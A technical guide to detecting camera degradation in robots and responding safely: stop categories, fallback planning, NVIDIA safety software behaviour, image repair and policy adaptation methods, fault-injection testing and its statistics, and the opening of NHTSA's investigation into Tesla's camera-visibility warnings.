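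According to the *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stops moving. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system fails.

A smeared lens doesn't stop the motors or their controller from working, so a category 1 stop is usually the better choice. The arm then stops along the path that was clear in the last good image. A category 0 stop is the backup if the arm doesn't slow down as commanded. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns that nobody should enter the area while a machine is coasting to a stop.

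Manufacturers describe category 2 differently. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, it is only for changing operating modes and must not be used to respond to danger. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists it among the stops the robot can initiate, but classifies the company's version as SS1 or SS2, safety functions from another standard. In an SS2 stop, a safety function keeps checking that the powered motors stay still. An arm that must stay powered near people needs this monitoring, because otherwise a software error could start it moving again.

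The gripper needs its own analysis because a vacuum gripper may drop its load when the pump stops, even though brakes can hold the arm's joints without power.

### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose an arm is carrying a pan of hot oil at 0.5 m/s when its camera fails. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the oil's surface by about 12°. In a pan 24 cm wide, the oil rises about 2.4 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. Braking at 1 m/s² halves the rise but doubles the braking distance from 6.3 to 12.5 cm. The load therefore limits how hard the arm may brake, and the arm's speed limit has to be based on the gentler braking.

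Holding the pan still is safe only for a while, since someone may walk under it or the motors may overheat. The arm could instead use its joint sensors to retrace its path and return the pan to the stove. That path was clear a few seconds ago, but someone may have reached into it since. Stopping on contact is too late when the pan holds hot oil, so the arm should retreat only if a separate sensor confirms that nobody is in the way.

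A walking robot can't freeze in mid-step. In a simple pendulum model of balance, a robot with speed *v* and its center of mass at height *h* comes to rest if it places its foot *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of its center of mass, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, that distance is 15 cm. The robot therefore has to finish the step and bring its feet together, and the last good image must show safe ground for at least that step. The robot also needs power to stay balanced, so a category 1 stop, which cuts power after the robot halts, makes it fall unless it first crouches or leans on a support.

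A drone falls if it loses power, and hovering is safe only if the drone can detect whether it is drifting. In one of the simulations described below, the wind could push a drone sideways at about 0.33 m/s, or 10 m in 30 seconds, if the drone did not correct for it. Landing immediately could put the drone on a road.

### Planning the fallback before vision fails

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, restrict a robot's normal movements so that it always has a safe response available. They use *model predictive control* (MPC), in which the robot plans a short series of movements, makes the first one, then plans again.

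Their controller calculates two plans at every step. The main plan uses the camera and pursues the task. The fallback plan uses only the other sensors and must end in a *recovery region*, a set of conditions in which the robot can stay safe without the camera. For a drone, this could be standing still on a field. Both plans begin with the same movement, so after making it the drone can still follow the rest of the fallback plan. If an alarm comes, the drone switches to the last fallback plan it calculated beforehand.

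In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. It kept the landing area on the near side within reach, then slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a fallback plan that ended on the far side. With a simpler controller that looked for a landing place only after vision failed, the drone came down on the strip. In another simulation, the drone was already landing, so the fallback was to climb away.

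The method needs five things that don't depend on the failed camera:

- Other sensors must provide enough information to follow the fallback plan. The simulated drone still knew its orientation and velocity, but not its position.
- The planner needs a model of how the robot moves and an upper limit on disturbances such as wind.
- It needs a limit on the position error while the camera is working normally, because the fallback starts from the last camera-based estimate.
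- It must know where the recovery regions are and that they will stay clear.
- The alarm must come no later than the moment when the position error exceeds its limit.

For example, suppose the camera gives the drone's position to within 5 cm, and the wind can push it sideways at up to 0.2 m/s during a blind descent of 3 seconds. The drone could land up to 65 cm from its target, so the landing area must extend at least that far from the target in every direction.

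The last requirement can conflict with a persistence rule. Five frames at 30 per second take 167 ms, but the simulated drone replanned every 150 ms, so its latest fallback plan could be based on a bad image by the time of the alarm. The engineer would have to keep an older plan and allow for the drone's movement since that plan was made, or plan for a larger position error.

The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor, but Sinha and colleagues tested an imperfect one on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera and braked to a stop as its fallback. The vision network had been trained only on images of clear mornings, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. They set the alarm threshold using 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With a 10% limit on the risk of failure, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise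 have ended in failure.

An arm could use the same method by moving only where it can still stop and hold its load away from people. This may require a slower or longer route.

### Tracing an alarm through NVIDIA's safety software

NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint uses cameras fixed around a workplace to control the machines in it. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe version 1.3 (2026) as an early-access release with some features not ready for production. One sample application monitors the distance between a person and a walking robot. The robot moves normally beyond 2 m, slows between 1 and 2 m, and makes an emergency stop below 1 m.

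SAIM, the camera monitor, raises an alarm by marking a camera as invalid. A second program combines the events from all the cameras, such as a person coming within 1 m, attaches each camera's health status, and passes the events to the Safety Decision Maker, which sends commands to the machine. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the decision maker must discard events from an invalid camera and choose one command for all the remaining events.

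In the guide's sample code, the last event in a batch determines the command, so an event reporting a safe distance can cancel an earlier one that required a stop. An engineer who adapts this code should give the most serious event priority.

Discarding an event also doesn't stop the robot. Suppose the only camera covering an aisle becomes invalid while the others keep working. The decision maker then has no usable events from the aisle and may send no new command. NVIDIA's sample receiver, which simulates the robot's end of the connection, collects commands for 100 ms and obeys the most cautious one. If no command arrives in that time, it keeps the previous action, so a robot moving at normal speed keeps going.

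Keeping the previous action makes sense when one message goes missing, but not when a camera has failed. The integrator could make the robot stop after three empty windows. At 0.5 m/s, the robot would travel 15 cm before starting to brake.

The walking-robot application needs a 3D setup that merges several cameras into one view, and the resulting events don't identify the cameras they came from. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* warns that the software therefore doesn't treat these events as untrusted when one camera is invalid. A smeared lens could distort the measured distance, and the software would not discard it.

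If all the safety-relevant cameras become invalid, the decision maker *latches* a safe state, meaning it keeps sending the fail-safe commands, even after the fault clears, until it accepts a request to release the latch. It does the same for four other faults: lost heartbeats, an error in the program that combines events, outdated decision data, and missing or out-of-order messages.

*Heartbeats* are regular messages that show a connection is working. The decision maker is due to receive one every 2 seconds and by default allows ten misses, so it can take about 20 seconds to detect a lost connection. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 10 m in that time. The receiver's own heartbeat check takes about 55 seconds by default. The sample launch commands raise the receiver's limit to 100 misses, or about nine minutes, which NVIDIA recommends only for demonstrations.

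NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the decision logic to the integrator. If the robot doesn't acknowledge a command within 3 seconds, SDM only logs a warning. Because a stop command can get lost, the robot should have its own timeout.

### Repairing the image instead of stopping

A robot that can restore a blurred image may not need to stop. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a repair network called ACO-MoE, described in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*. For each image, one part of the network chooses one of several repair modules, which then calculates a correction for every pixel. They trained the version for the real robot on clean images paired with artificially damaged copies.

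The test used an AgileX Piper arm controlled by π0.5. The arm had to put a cube in a box in one task and a cup on a coaster in the other. The table combines the results from both tasks.

| Condition | Successes without repair | Successes with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Added motion blur | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Dimmed room with added noise | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

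Repairing both camera images took 1.3 ms, compared with 116 ms for a policy call. All image processing, including resizing, took 5.5 to 9.7 ms on the robot's computer, which is fast enough to repair every image.

The improvement is large, but the blur came from the same program that produced the training examples. Real grease could look different, and Fang and colleagues leave tests with dirty lenses to future work. In simulation, the repair network also helped with six kinds of damage that it did not train on, keeping 70% to 97% of the average score achieved with clean images.

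Repairing the image isn't always necessary. In a comparison of planned movements, even the strongest artificial rain, snow, haze, noise and compression increased the error in π0.5's joint positions by no more than 8%, whereas strong motion blur increased it by 134%.

### How the robot can know that a repaired image is true

A repaired image is an estimate, and the network can produce a sharp picture even where the camera recorded nothing useful. ACO-MoE's training mainly minimizes the average absolute error in each pixel, which is lowest when the network predicts the median of the values the pixel could plausibly have had. Suppose a smear completely hides part of the table, and a hand is there in 1% of such cases. The median shows an empty table, so the repaired image would show an empty table even when the hand is there.

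The repaired image would also pass a sharpness check, so the runtime monitor has to examine the original image. The robot should record which regions the network changed substantially.

One way to test a repaired image is to blur it again and compare the result with what the camera recorded. A large difference shows that the repair is wrong, but the repair can also be wrong when the two match closely, because many sharp images can produce the same blurred one.

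Independent measurements provide better evidence. A second camera can confirm where the cup is, and joint sensors can confirm where the gripper should appear in the image, as in ActFovea. Neither check rules out a person's hand in a region that only the damaged camera can see. The robot can use the repaired image to continue its task, but it needs another sensor to show that its path is clear. Without that sensor, it should stay within the space that was clear in the last good image.

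### Adapting the policy or choosing another movement

Lee and colleagues adjust the policy rather than repair the image. Their method, SALT, compares the new action chunk with the unused part of the previous one, which the policy planned before the damage. It changes a small set of numbers inside the policy to bring the two plans closer, then recalculates the chunk. It repeats this at each later policy call.

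SALT needs no examples of damaged images, but its improvement is much smaller than ACO-MoE's, although the results aren't directly comparable because the policies, tasks and damage differed. In simulation, success under five kinds of damage rose from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T. On the real arm, with the lights off or a mesh over one camera, successes across three tasks rose from 16 to 31 out of 120 trials, so the robot still failed in about three-quarters of them with SALT.

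The adjusted policy also relies on an old view of the scene. If someone reaches into the arm's path after the lens gets dirty, SALT pulls the new plan toward one made when the path was clear. SALT made almost no difference when the images were bad from the start, because it had no good plan to copy.

The robot also has to wait for the new chunk while the update is calculated. On a data-center chip, a policy call with an update took about 560 ms for SmolVLA and 720 ms for GR00T, compared with 135 to 140 ms normally. The detector that starts the updates activated in 26.5% of clean SmolVLA runs. These false alarms barely affected the success rate, but they would make the detector unsuitable for triggering stops.

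*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot three possible responses: continuing with the policy's plan, moving the camera and getting a new plan from the policy, or moving the gripper to grasp the object again. A world model predicts the result of each, and the robot picks the one with the highest predicted progress.

ForkCast was tested in simulation with the target object either hidden behind a thin pillar or moved by 4 cm. Across both problems, it raised π0.5's successes from 8 of 60 runs to 18, compared with 13 for the best fixed rule. A version that tried every response in the simulator before choosing succeeded in only 19 runs, so the main limitation was the set of available responses rather than the choice among them.

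None of ForkCast's three responses stops the robot. ForkCast always picks the option with the most predicted progress toward the goal, even if all of them are dangerous, and that progress is a poor indicator of whether a hand is in the way. An engineer would have to make it reject unsafe options first and hold the robot still if no options remained.

ForkCast took 1.44 seconds of computation to choose what to do, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 72 cm. This time doesn't include moving the camera, which ForkCast does before every choice, even if it then continues with the original plan. On the real robot, turning the camera took up to 1 second and raising it took about 5 seconds. The arm should therefore stop before the camera moves to find a better view. Moving the camera can reveal an object behind a pillar or avoid glare, but it doesn't help with grease on the lens.

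Of the three methods, only ACO-MoE is fast enough to run on every frame without a noticeable delay. It suits mild image damage of a known kind, while another sensor protects people. SALT and ForkCast are better for helping a robot finish its task after it has reached a safe state.

### Handing over to a person

Sinha and colleagues criticize earlier systems for assuming that a fallback, such as handing control to a person, is automatically safe. The person may be busy, may not understand the scene immediately, or may see only the same smeared image as the robot.

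A remote operator needs the original live image and the last good one, each with the time it was taken. Any repaired image on the screen should be clearly labeled. The operator also needs to know the arm's position, what load it is holding and what caused the alarm, and needs a view from another camera. Without that view, the operator can't check the area the failed camera covered and should send someone to look.

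A robot has to reach a state it can maintain before it alerts an operator, because the operator needs time to take over. If the operator takes 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 5 to open the video and 10 to understand the scene, a robot that keeps moving at 0.5 m/s will travel 10 m in that time. An arm can hold its load or set it down, and a drone should land if its battery might run out before the operator responds. A car in traffic has no equally simple way to wait, so a late alert can leave its driver too little time to react.

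The robot should also have a plan in case nobody answers, such as putting down the load, applying its brakes and removing power after a set time. If an operator is controlling the robot remotely and the connection fails, it should stop again without waiting for a command.

False alarms limit how many robots one person can supervise. A robot with nine false alarms an hour, as in the earlier example, needs nine minutes of attention an hour if each alarm takes one minute to handle. Twenty such robots would need at least three operators, and some alarms would still have to wait when several came at once.

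A person standing nearby can see the scene directly and clean the lens, but has to come within the robot's reach. Before the person approaches, the robot should be stopped, with its power off and its load supported. No one else should be able to restart it remotely while the person is there.

### Restarting safely

After a full stop, the robot shouldn't resume just because the image looks normal again. If sunlight flickers through a doorway, the robot could keep stopping and starting, and the arm could move while someone who had stepped in to help was beside it. A latch prevents this by keeping the robot stopped until it receives an explicit release. A slowdown can end automatically once the image has stayed good for a set time.

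In NVIDIA's software, the machine's controller has to send a release request, which the decision maker rejects if any fault is still active. The decision maker has no view of the work area, so NVIDIA tells the operator to confirm first that the scene is safe. For the forklift application, this means confirming that the forklift is outside the trailer and nobody is inside it.

An explicit request can also come from a script instead of a person, and the sample receiver sends one automatically after it restarts. If the fault has cleared by then, restarting the receiver releases the latch without anyone checking the trailer. An integrator who wants a person to approve every restart has to remove this automatic request.

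Camera recovery also doesn't restore events the software missed. The forklift application counts people as they enter and leave the trailer. If someone enters while the camera is invalid, the decision maker discards the event and may still count zero people after the camera recovers. Before restarting, the operator should check who is inside and correct the count.

The robot's memory can also be outdated, so it should discard the remaining action chunk, take new images and plan again from its current position. If SALT has adjusted the policy, the robot should restore the original settings. The monitor should compare the new images with its fixed clean-lens reference.

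The first movement should be slow and stay within space that the new images show is clear. If the same alarm returns several times in an hour, the robot should stay stopped until someone finds the cause.

Each restart also adds risk. The robot in Sinha and colleagues' method never returns to normal operation after an alarm. Letting it resume would require a more complex statistical analysis, because theirs covers the monitor only up to the first fault in a run. An engineer could treat each restart as a new run if the conditions still match those used to set the threshold. A task with four restarts would then count as five runs, so a 5% limit on the risk of failure in each run would become a 25% limit for the whole task.

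## Testing whether the monitor works

A monitor that scores well on recorded runs can still stop a real robot too late. The most direct test is *fault injection*, in which an engineer degrades the camera input while the robot is moving and measures whether and where the robot stops.

### Injecting a fault and measuring the stop

Before the first trial, the engineer fixes every threshold and decides what counts as a pass, such as stopping within the 18 cm of clear space in the earlier example. Each trial then follows the same steps:

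1. Start a normal task, with soft dummies in place of people and a separate emergency stop within reach.
2. Take the next fault from a prepared list that gives its type, strength and camera, and have a program choose the start time at random.
3. Inject the fault while the robot is moving, and log the time.
4. Log when the monitor raises the alarm, when the stop command reaches the controller, and when the joint sensors show that the arm is still.
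5. Calculate how far the tool moved between the start of the fault and standstill.
6. Remove the fault and check that the robot stays stopped until someone releases it.

Lee and colleagues followed part of this procedure. In simulation, each fault began at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through a normal run. On the real arm, the faults always began at the same point in a given task, and the arm paused for three seconds while the operator switched off the lights or covered the lens. The pause makes little difference when measuring task success, but stopping distance can't be measured if the arm is already still. A relay that switches off the lamp, or a small motor that swings a greasy glass plate in front of the lens, can introduce the fault while the arm is moving.

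Some trials should start the fault just after an action chunk begins, which is the worst case for a monitor that checks only between chunks.

Digital faults are easier to repeat than physical ones, but the software must add them before the video reaches either the monitor or the policy. They also leave out some of the delay before an alarm, because the camera has already exposed and transferred the image when the software alters it. When a real lamp fails, the camera's automatic exposure might also slow the frame rate, which doesn't happen with a digital fault. An engineer can use digital faults for most trials and compare the alarm times with those from a smaller set of physical trials.

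### Repeating the test at several speeds

Trials at different speeds show whether a long stopping distance comes from a slow alarm or weak brakes. Dividing the stopping-distance formula by the speed gives a straight line:

*d*/*v* = *T* + *v*/(2*a*)

Suppose the arm travels 7.41 cm at 0.25 m/s and 17.95 cm at 0.5 m/s. Then *d*/*v* is 0.296 s at the lower speed and 0.359 s at the higher one. The slope of *d*/*v* against *v* is 0.25, so the braking rate *a* is 2 m/s², and extending the line to zero speed gives a delay *T* of 0.234 s. If a later test gives the same slope but a higher *T*, something between the camera and the controller has slowed down, while a steeper slope means weaker braking.

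Testing at a third speed shows whether the points form a line. The engineer should repeat the test at each speed with the heaviest load and record the longest distance as well as the average, because the longest distance determines how much clear space the robot needs.

### Choosing realistic strengths

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a public set of 10,030 simulated tasks with seven kinds of change, including lighting and sensor noise. The researchers ran four policies on the tasks and used the results to sort the tasks into five difficulty levels. These levels help engineers compare policies, but they don't correspond to a physical amount of dirt or darkness.

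The image corruptions in *LIBERO-Plus* also have numerical settings, which Lee and colleagues used. Their Gaussian blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels at level 3 and 5 pixels at level 5. The effect depends on image size, because 5 pixels is 2% of the width of a 256-pixel-wide image but only 0.4% of the width of a 1,280-pixel-wide one. An engineer who copies the setting to a higher-resolution camera therefore tests a much milder fault.

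A higher level isn't always more harmful, either. In *LIBERO-MOR*, GR00T completed 62.0%, 66.5% and 61.0% of tasks at three rising levels of brightness change, and 61.5%, 67.0% and 65.0% at three rising levels of compression. Differences this small may be chance, but the danger from these faults clearly didn't rise steadily with their level. With camera shake, success did fall as the level rose, from 66.0% to 64.0% and then to 31.5%.

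*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) presents software for testing SLAM programs, which use camera images to map a robot's surroundings and track its position. The paper describes most faults in real-world units. The table shows the mildest and most severe settings in its experiments.

| Fault | Mildest | Most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3 mm per hour | 200 mm per hour |
| Fog at night | 200 m visibility | 10 m visibility |
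| Motion blur, combined with rain | 30 km/h, 33 ms exposure | 120 km/h, 100 ms exposure |
| Video compression | 5 megabits per second | 0.3 megabits per second |
| Dropped frames | 10% | 50% |
| Dirt on the lens | 15 particles | 150 particles |

For motion blur, the program first calculates how far the camera moves forward during one exposure:

Δ*Z* = (*s*/3.6) × (*e*/1000)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *e* is the exposure time in milliseconds and Δ*Z* is in meters. It then uses the distance to each point in the scene to calculate how far that point moves in the image.

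A wrist camera approaching a table at 0.5 m/s moves 1.65 cm during a 33 ms exposure. A point 200 pixels from the center of the image then smears over about 12 pixels if it is 30 cm away, and about 3 pixels if it is 1.2 m away. A 10 ms exposure reduces the nearer point's smear to about 3 pixels. With this calculation, an engineer can test the monitor on the amount of blur that the robot's own speed and lighting would produce.

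The model covers only forward movement through a scene where nothing else moves. A wrist camera often moves sideways, which blurs nearby objects more. With a focal length of 600 pixels, moving the same 1.65 cm sideways smears a point 30 cm away over 33 pixels. The dirt setting is also less physically realistic than the others, because it specifies a number of particles, which doesn't describe a film of grease. Photographs taken through real dirty plates are a better guide for grease.

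Faults can also occur together. Hefny and colleagues tested three SLAM programs outdoors, and rain combined with lens dirt increased the position error of all three by more than either fault alone. When Fei and colleagues combined pairs of changes, the policy consistently did worse than it would have if the effects were independent. Tests should therefore include pairs of faults that are likely to occur together, such as dim light and motion blur.

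### Finding the strength at which the robot becomes dangerous

Testing at only a few fixed levels of image degradation can miss a sudden change in performance. Hefny and colleagues looked for the fog density at which a SLAM program's position error exceeded 1.5 m. They started with one visibility at which the program failed and one at which it worked, tested the midpoint, and kept halving the interval. The error was 0.30 m at 24 m visibility and 28.3 m at 21 m. The search took eight trials instead of the 37 needed to step through the whole range.

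To test a camera monitor, an engineer can run two searches, one for the mildest fault that makes the robot act dangerously and one for the mildest fault that triggers the alarm. If blur becomes dangerous at 6 pixels and the alarm starts at 4, the monitor has a margin of 2 pixels. If the alarm starts at 8, the monitor misses dangerous blur between 6 and 8 pixels.

The method assumes that stronger faults are always worse, so the engineer should check this by also testing a few fault levels that are not near the boundary. A robot may succeed once and fail the next time under identical conditions, so each level needs several trials.

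### Faults that a simple test leaves out

The engineer should test the monitor with a fault in each camera separately, because covering every camera at once is the easiest fault to detect. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success fell almost to zero, but with only the scene camera black, three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. A robot can therefore keep working with part of its view gone, and a monitor can miss the fault. For example, a monitor that averages the quality scores of two cameras and stops the robot below 0.4 would miss one black camera, because a perfect score of 1 and a score of 0 average 0.5. For some policies, Lee and colleagues' detector uses only the scene camera, so a fault in the wrist camera alone wouldn't trigger it.

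For slow faults, the engineer should increase the fault's strength over one second, ten seconds and several minutes in separate runs, and record its strength when the robot comes to rest. The monitor passes if that strength is below the danger level. To imitate dust that builds up over weeks, the engineer can fit a series of plates, each slightly dirtier than the last, and let the robot work for a while with each. This gives any self-updating reference time to adapt to the dirt, which is the weakness the test has to expose.

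When the start of the danger is uncertain, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose in *EgoOddball* that reviewers mark an interval instead of a single moment, and that a warning count only if it arrives early enough before the interval begins. For example, if reviewers place the start of the danger between 4.0 and 4.6 s and the arm needs 0.25 s to brake, the stop command must reach the controller by 3.75 s.

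Someone other than the monitor's designers should also add faults to the list that the designers didn't plan for, such as a cracked lens, colored bands across the image, two swapped camera cables and a camera knocked sideways. The report should give these results separately, because a combined figure would hide a weakness like that of Ma and colleagues' surveillance program, which missed nearly every fault outside its design limits.

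### Alarms that come before the fault

An alarm before the fault begins is a false alarm, even if a real fault follows. With SmolVLA, Lee and colleagues' detector first activated at or after the start of the fault in 90.9% of 1,000 simulated runs, and before it in 9.0%. Counting any activation as a detection would give a detection rate of 99.9%.

With the GR00T policy, the detector activated in time in 67.4% of the runs, too early in 8.0%, and never in 24.6%. It caught more than 90% of the runs with three types of blur but only 31.5% of those with motion blur. Results should therefore be reported separately for each fault and policy.

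A monitor also looks better if the test counts alarms for a long period after each fault. Suppose a monitor ignores the camera and raises false alarms at random, one a minute on average. It appears to detect 28% of faults if any alarm in the 20 s after a fault counts, but less than 1% if only alarms in the first 0.5 s count. The engineer should base the counting period on the available stopping distance.

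### How a clock can look like a failure detector

Most published tests of robot monitors use task failures instead of injected faults, and differences in recording length can distort the results. Failed attempts usually have longer recordings, because recording stops when the robot succeeds or reaches the time limit. An alarm that sounds after a set time flags mostly failures, since most successful runs have already ended.

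Li and colleagues measured this effect with a clock that uses no sensors. They calibrated and scored the clock on FIPER's own five tasks, using the same method as for FIPER, which combines unfamiliarity with uncertain actions. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The last column includes only runs still going at a quarter of the maximum time.

| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, time-weighted accuracy | Clock, time-weighted accuracy | FIPER, balanced accuracy at a quarter of the time |
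|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66.1% | 72.6% | 54.2% | 51.1% | 54.7% |
| Stacking blocks | 73.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 50.0% | 60.1% |
| Pushing a T (PushT) | 71.2% | 97.1% | 55.4% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Folding a rope | 85.0% | 85.0% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 66.9% |
| Pushing a chair | 96.9% | 100% | 83.6% | 83.3% | Too few runs |

On PushT, all 198 failed runs lasted until the 38-step limit. At one setting, the clock raised an alarm after 29 steps, so it flagged every failure but only 11% of the successes.

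With a similar setting, FIPER raised an alarm before step 29 in 79% of the PushT failures it detected, which suggests that it wasn't also relying only on elapsed time. It did worse than the clock on this task mainly because of false alarms. FIPER flagged 98.3% of failures but passed only 44.1% of successes, while the clock passed 94.1%.

The effect is not limited to FIPER. Li and colleagues calculated the best balanced accuracy that any clock could reach from the run lengths alone:

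highest balanced accuracy = ½(1 + *D*)

*D* is the largest amount, at any step, by which the share of successful runs that have ended exceeds the share of failed runs that have ended. If 90% of successes but no failures have ended by step 30, *D* is 0.9 and a clock can reach 95%. In 21 of the 25 sets of recordings released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, a clock could reach at least 76%. In the other four sets, most successful runs also continued to the time limit.

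To isolate the cause, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new simulated runs with GR00T. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50.0% when every run continued to a fixed time limit. It rose to 96.5% when they cut each successful run at the moment of success, although the robot's behavior was the same. They acknowledge that this result was nearly guaranteed, because every failure lasted until the limit.

Some monitors explicitly use elapsed time. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses π0.5's internal numbers to estimate how much of a task remains, and compares this with how much should remain at that moment. If a frozen camera kept the estimate from changing, the score would still rise as time passed. With successful runs that average 20 s and an alarm threshold of 0.25, the alarm would come after 5 s, during which a tool moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 2.5 m.

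In simulation, with a false alarm rate of 5%, this monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the runs, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked by hand when each failure began, but they gave detection times as fractions of the whole run, not as the delay from the start of the failure to the alarm, which is what an engineer needs.

### Comparing runs at the same elapsed time

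Li and colleagues address this by choosing a moment, leaving out every run that has already ended, and checking which of the remaining runs the monitor has flagged. A monitor that uses only elapsed time would flag all of these runs or none of them, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%. By this measure, FIPER did better than chance on the tasks of sorting and stacking blocks a quarter of the way through. On PushT, it was not clearly better than chance a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.

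The test has to compare successful and failed runs of the same task, because if one task fails more often than another, a monitor can score above chance just by recognizing the task. The comparison also needs enough successes and failures. Li and colleagues required at least five of each, but only four successful chair-pushing runs were still going a quarter of the way through. The successful runs that last that long are also the slower ones, which may be harder to tell from failures.

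*Time-weighted accuracy* instead gives less credit for late alarms. A failure flagged at step *t* gets a credit of 1 − *t*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the maximum number of steps. On PushT, an alarm at step 29 gets 1 − 29/37, or 22%. The final score is the average of the credit for failures and the share of successes with no alarm.

The clock never significantly beat FIPER on this measure and did clearly worse on the block-stacking and rope-folding tasks, which supports the claim that FIPER gives early warnings. However, a clock could still score slightly above FIPER on block stacking (64.6%) and PushT (57.0%) if the best possible alarm time were chosen with knowledge of the test runs.

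When Li and colleagues chose FIPER's settings on half of the runs and tested them on the other half, instead of using the same runs for both, time-weighted accuracy fell by an average of 4.0 percentage points.

### How much the camera images added

Li and colleagues also tested whether images improve failure prediction when the monitor already has the robot's state and actions. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. They finalized the monitors before collecting 416 new runs, but one task had only four successes left at the quarter mark, so the test did not meet their own minimum.

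A second test used 1,248 runs of two simulated tasks. Adding images raised AUROC by 0.0035 (95% confidence interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), or about one more pair of runs ranked correctly in every 286. Li and colleagues had set 0.02 as the smallest useful improvement.

Vision can still be useful despite this small gain. The policy chooses its actions from the images, so the actions already contain some visual information. In the 816 GR00T runs, a score based only on image unfamiliarity reached AUROCs of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68 among runs still going at the three comparison times. A score based only on elapsed time would reach 0.50.

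The audit also concerns task failure, so it provides little evidence of how well a monitor detects a smeared lens. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues edited the images from 20 real chair-pushing runs. Covering a quarter of each image with a black square raised the average unfamiliarity score from 0.033 to 0.433, but lowered the AUROC for predicting failure from 0.94 to 0.33. The robot had made those runs with clean images, so the square couldn't have caused any of the failures. The score responded to the damage, as a camera monitor's score should, but it no longer indicated which runs would fail.

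If the faults in a fault-injection test always begin at the same time, a timer can pass the test without detecting anything. For example, if the engineer covers the lens 10 s into every run, an alarm set to go off at 10.1 s would pass without using the camera. Starting the faults at random times prevents this, and running a timer through the same test is an easy way to check whether the test has this flaw.

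### How many trials are enough

If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*

If the monitor catches all 60 injected faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate, *p*, is 4.9%, so it could still miss about one fault in 20. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7%.

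The limit applies only to the mixture of faults in the test. If the 60 trials cover six faults ten times each, the limit for each fault is 26%. A monitor that misses a quarter of all freezes but detects every other fault would pass all 60 trials about one time in 18. Repeating a fault with the arm in the same position adds little information, so the trials should vary the position, load, lighting and stage of the task.

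Measuring the false alarm rate requires long sessions of ordinary work without injected faults. If no false alarms occur in *H* hours, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*H* per hour. It therefore takes 24 hours without a false stop to show that the robot averages no more than one per eight-hour shift. If three false stops occur during the test, it takes about 62 hours. The sessions should include sunrise, people switching lamps on and off, shiny objects and close views of bare surfaces, because a quiet night in a closed laboratory would give a misleadingly low rate.

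### What the test report must contain

- The robot, load, cameras, policy, monitor version and thresholds, with confirmation that the engineer fixed the thresholds before the test.
- For each fault, its type, physical strength, speed of onset and affected camera, and whether it was digital or physical.
- The number of injections and misses for each fault, with the highest miss rate compatible with them at 95% confidence.
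- The period after the start of a fault in which an alarm counts as a detection, and the number of alarms that came before the fault.
- The median and longest times from fault to alarm, from alarm to the controller's receipt of the command, and from there to standstill.
- The longest distance traveled at each speed, next to the clear distance available.
- For slow faults, the strength at which the robot stopped and the strength at which it becomes dangerous.
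- Separate results for faults that the designers didn't plan for.
- The hours of fault-free work, the conditions, the number of separate false stops and the highest hourly rate compatible with them.
- The score of a simple clock in the same test.
- For tests of task failure, the rule for ending a run, the lengths of successful and failed runs, and the number of each still going at every comparison time.
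- Every trial left out of the results, with the reason.

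## Tesla's camera degradation warnings and the US safety investigation

About 3.2 million Teslas in the United States have a driving system that relies on cameras alone. The system includes a monitor that should warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether those warnings come in time.

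The driving system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also sent new and existing cars a software update with what NHTSA calls a *degradation detection system*, a runtime monitor that alerts the driver when camera input is degraded.

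### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and four of Tesla's reports described cars that crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) alleges that FSD failed to react appropriately to poor visibility.

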